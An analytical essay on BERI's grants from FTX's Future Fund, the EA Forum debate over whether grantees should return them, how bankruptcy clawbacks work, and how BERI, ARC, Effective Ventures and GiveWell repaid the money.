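The one well-documented grant is for $100,000. The EA Forum entry on BERI cites the Future Fund's grants page for it. Another editor had added the figure, and Bernath kept it in his July 2022 breakdown.

The entry does not give the grant's purpose. BERI had advertised for a deputy director two days before Bernath's edit, and $100,000 would have paid most of a year's salary at about his own level. The grant may have been for that post, but the timing and the amount are weak evidence.

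Lists of the fund's regrants also show $155,000 to BERI for a machine-learning competition in the video game Minecraft. This was the 2022 edition of MineRL BASALT, in which teams use human feedback to train AI systems on tasks that are hard to score automatically, such as building a beautiful waterfall. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022), written by the competition's organisers and participants, names the Future Fund among four financial supporters. It does not mention BERI, although BERI's founder, Critch, sat on the advisory board.

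Other evidence makes it likely that the money went through BERI. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy had paid BERI $70,000 for the 2021 edition, so BERI had handled funding for the competition before. The amount is also plausible. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) advertised $20,000 in prizes and another $100,000 for especially surprising results. A regrant of $155,000 could have covered both and left $35,000 for other costs, such as paying the 65 online workers whose judgements *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* used to rank the entries. But there were three other sponsors, and none of this proves that BERI received the full amount.

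BERI's 2023 accounts show $389,745 in returned grants, about $135,000 more than the two listed grants combined. The difference suggests that BERI had received more from FTX than these lists show, but it could also be money returned to another donor. The table gives FTX's share of BERI's income under each assumption.

| FTX money assumed | Share of BERI's receipts from 2017 to July 2022 (about $17 million) | Share of BERI's 2022 revenue ($6.86 million), if all of it arrived that year |
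|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (documented grant) | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| $255,000 (with the Minecraft regrant) | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| $389,745 (all grants returned in 2023) | 2.3% | 5.7% |

If Bernath's $17 million includes some of Tallinn's money twice, correcting the error would raise each lifetime share by at most a quarter of a percentage point. BERI could survive without FTX under every assumption.

### Bernath's question

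FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team announced their resignation the same day and warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments, ABI reported. Some researchers lost money they had been counting on, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later.

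That afternoon, Bernath posted *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* on the EA Forum (sawyer, 2022). He knew that the law might force grantees to repay, but he asked whether repaying could still be right when the law did not require it. He wanted people to discuss this before the facts came out, because grantees would have a strong motive to find reasons for keeping the money.

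Ten minutes later he gave his own tentative answer. If BERI's money turned out to have come from conduct he considered immoral, he thought he would return it, even if that meant canceling the projects it paid for. He was unsure where to draw that line. FTX had presumably earned some of its profits honestly, and he could not see how to tell, even in theory, whether BERI's grant had come from those profits. He also doubted that the FTX Foundation was really separate from the rest of FTX, and he did not want to return money to the people who had done wrong.

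Brad West argued that grantees should keep whatever the law let them keep. He wrote that they had done nothing wrong and that the money would do far more good in their work than it would for the average FTX customer. Another commenter, Ruby, objected that this kind of reasoning could lead someone to commit fraud. West replied that fraud destroys the trust people need to deal with each other, but that an innocent grantee who keeps a grant does not.

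West's reply distinguishes the grantee from the thief but gives the customer no say in the decision. If good results are enough to justify keeping stolen money, a charity may keep any amount stolen from anyone, as long as it thinks well enough of its own work, which charities usually do. Bernath worried about this motivated reasoning, and BERI would have been especially prone to it because nobody can measure how much a month of a programmer's time reduces existential risk.

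Jason, the most persistent advocate of repayment, compared a grant to a stolen car. If a thief gives your car to a friend, the friend can't keep it just because he would get more use out of it. Jason thought recipients didn't have to repay the money if they had given fair value for it without suspecting anything, or if they had already spent it or could no longer avoid spending it. He also thought a grant made before FTX's misconduct began would be clean, and that nobody yet knew when it began.

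Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, instead compared grantees to an electricity company that had sold power to FTX and, having delivered it, need not refund the payment. The comparison works best for grantees who had finished the work that the grant paid for. It gives little support to a charity that still had the money, and Yudkowsky accepted that such a grantee might return some or all of it once there was reason to believe it would reach the customers who had lost money.

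Geoffrey Miller wanted grantees to wait for the courts. He pointed out that it was unclear whom to pay, and that a grantee who paid the wrong party might have to pay again when the estate came to collect. These were good reasons to delay a payment, but not to spend the money in the meantime. Jason agreed about the delay, though he expected the moral position to become clear long before the legal one. The lawsuits over Bernard Madoff's fraud were still going on more than a decade after it collapsed.

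MichaelStJules proposed that large funders repay on the grantees' behalf. A few big payments would be simpler than hundreds of small ones, and individuals living on a grant would not lose their rent money. He thought the repayment should come out of budgets for the same causes that FTX had favoured, since otherwise a fraudster could permanently shift money towards them. One difficulty he saw was that FTX's gifts to long-term causes may have freed other donors to support something else, in which case some of the organisations that benefited had never received money from FTX.

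The proposal would have suited BERI, which could not use its restricted donations to settle a debt to FTX's customers. If BERI had already spent the FTX money, it would have had to repay it from its small unrestricted reserve or ask a donor to help.

### How a bankrupt company recovers a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, its property goes into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. In a clawback, the estate recovers money that the company paid out before it failed. According to Longterm Wiki, an estate can pursue preferential payments and fraudulent transfers.

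A preferential payment settles an old debt to one creditor shortly before bankruptcy, usually within 90 days, at the expense of other creditors. One person in Bernath's thread warned that grants from those 90 days might be at risk. But a charity is not usually its donor's creditor, so most grantees faced a greater risk from the rules on fraudulent transfers, which reach much older payments and can apply to a recipient who knew nothing of any fraud. A claim for BERI's $100,000 would have gone roughly as follows.

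1. The estate checks the date of the payment. Federal law covers the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws that the estate can also use often cover four. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so all of its grants were recent enough.
2. The estate has to show one of two things. Either FTX made the payment in order to cheat its creditors, or FTX was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The second route requires no bad intentions on anyone's part.
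3. BERI can defend itself by showing that it accepted the money in good faith and gave FTX value for it. Good faith alone is not enough. A company that sold FTX office chairs could meet this test easily, but BERI had used its donations to help university researchers, which gave FTX nothing it could use to pay its creditors. Federal law protects some gifts to charity, but only gifts from individuals, not from companies.
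4. If the estate wins, it can demand the value of the grant, whether or not BERI still has the money. The people BERI paid are in a better position. A programmer who did 80 hours of work for $4,000, with no reason for suspicion, has given fair value and can keep his pay.
5. The estate must sue within two years of the bankruptcy filing, which in FTX's case meant by November 2024, unless the charity has signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment does not extend it.

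The law was therefore harder on grantees than Jason, who would have excused a charity that had spent its grant before it knew of any wrongdoing. The law could require that charity to repay the grant from other income.

FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations, went after the largest first, and decided that the smallest were not worth the expense of recovering. The most senior of these lawyers charged roughly $2,000 an hour, and at that rate 50 hours of work would have cost as much as BERI's documented grant. BERI might have kept the money if it had held out until November 2024, but it could not have known that, and it would have had to keep a reserve in case the estate sued.

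### BERI's settlement and three others

BERI returned all its FTX funds before the deadline, after settlement proceedings with the estate. On 12 February 2024 Cooper shared the announcement *BERI Returns All FTX Funds* on the EA Forum, because many of the forum's readers had also received FTX money and might face claims of their own.

The settlement makes it harder to judge BERI's motives. Bernath had leaned towards returning tainted money from the first day, when he did not know whether anyone would ask for it. By the time BERI paid, it also had a legal reason to return the money, so the payment does not show what BERI would have done if the law had been on its side.

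BERI recorded $389,745 in returned grants in its 2023 accounts. This is the most likely figure for the settlement, so BERI had probably accepted by the end of that year that it would repay. The sum was more than half of BERI's unrestricted net assets at the start of 2023, yet those assets fell by only about $20,000 during the year. BERI may still have been holding much of the FTX money, unspent and restricted to its original purpose. This could include the Minecraft prize money, because FTX failed more than two weeks before the conference where the competition took place. Alternatively, BERI may have repaid from unrestricted money and made up the difference with new income.

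Three other organisations were more explicit about where their repayments came from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside until there was a responsible way to return it. ARC called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to fill the gap, but it thought the question was harder for groups that had spent theirs.

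Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects, had far more at stake. They paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures said that all of this money was either original FTX money or came from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement. Its projects could then assure new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. MichaelStJules had proposed a similar arrangement, in which willing donors would cover part of the debt.

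GiveWell, which recommends charities that work on global health and poverty, had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and had passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in return the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the grants.

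| Organisation | FTX money received | Amount returned | Source of the repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | $100,000 documented, probably more | All of it, by BERI's account; $389,745 in returned grants in 2023 | Unclear |
| ARC | $1.25 million | All, less legal and administrative expenses | Mostly the unspent grant |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | All of the 2022 money | FTX money, and other gifts with the donors' consent |
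| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through the New Venture Fund | $625,000 | Unrestricted funds |

GiveWell's half was $750,000, so it deducted $125,000 for costs and paid $625,000. If the New Venture Fund paid the same amount, the estate recovered $1.25 million of the $1.5 million. That is a fairly high proportion for money that had gone to other charities six months before FTX collapsed, so having spent it gave GiveWell little protection.

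### Once customers were due to get their dollars back

In November 2022, most people assumed that FTX's customers would lose a large part of their savings. By the time of BERI's announcement, this looked much less likely. In late January 2024, a lawyer for the estate had told the bankruptcy court that customers and creditors would probably be repaid in full, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). The estate described this as an objective and did not guarantee it.

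Some of the estate's money came from investments Bankman-Fried had made. FTX had put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and the estate sold about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). By the spring of 2024, the estate had also collected about $70 million from charities without suing, a small amount compared with the billions owed to FTX's customers and other creditors.

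Full repayment meant the dollar value of each account on the day of the bankruptcy. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $17,000. By May 2024 a bitcoin was worth more than $60,000, but the customer would get only some interest on top of the original claim. Many customers had already sold their claims to firms that specialise in distressed assets, according to Axios' *FTX, Alameda ordered to pay $12.7B to creditors* (2024), so some of the later payments went to investors who had lost nothing in the collapse. The delay harmed customers who kept their claims. When repayments began in February 2025, a customer representative quoted by McGrath (2025) spoke of suicides, depression and divorces over the previous two and a half years.

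This helps West's argument more than Jason's. West had compared the good a grant could do with what the same money could do for a customer. Once customers were going to get their dollars back anyway, an extra $100,000 from BERI would do less for them, and part of it might go to an investment firm. Jason's argument was about ownership, and the owner of a stolen car still has a right to it even if he turns out to be less poor than everyone thought. Customers also had not got back what they owned, because they had deposited bitcoin and received its price from one of the worst weeks in the market's history.

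ARC had expressly kept the right to change its mind if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full, but it returned the grant anyway. BERI had less opportunity to reconsider. Its accounts suggest that it agreed to its settlement in 2023, before the estate's lawyer told the court that customers were expected to be repaid in full. Customers could still reasonably fear then that they would get only part of their money back.
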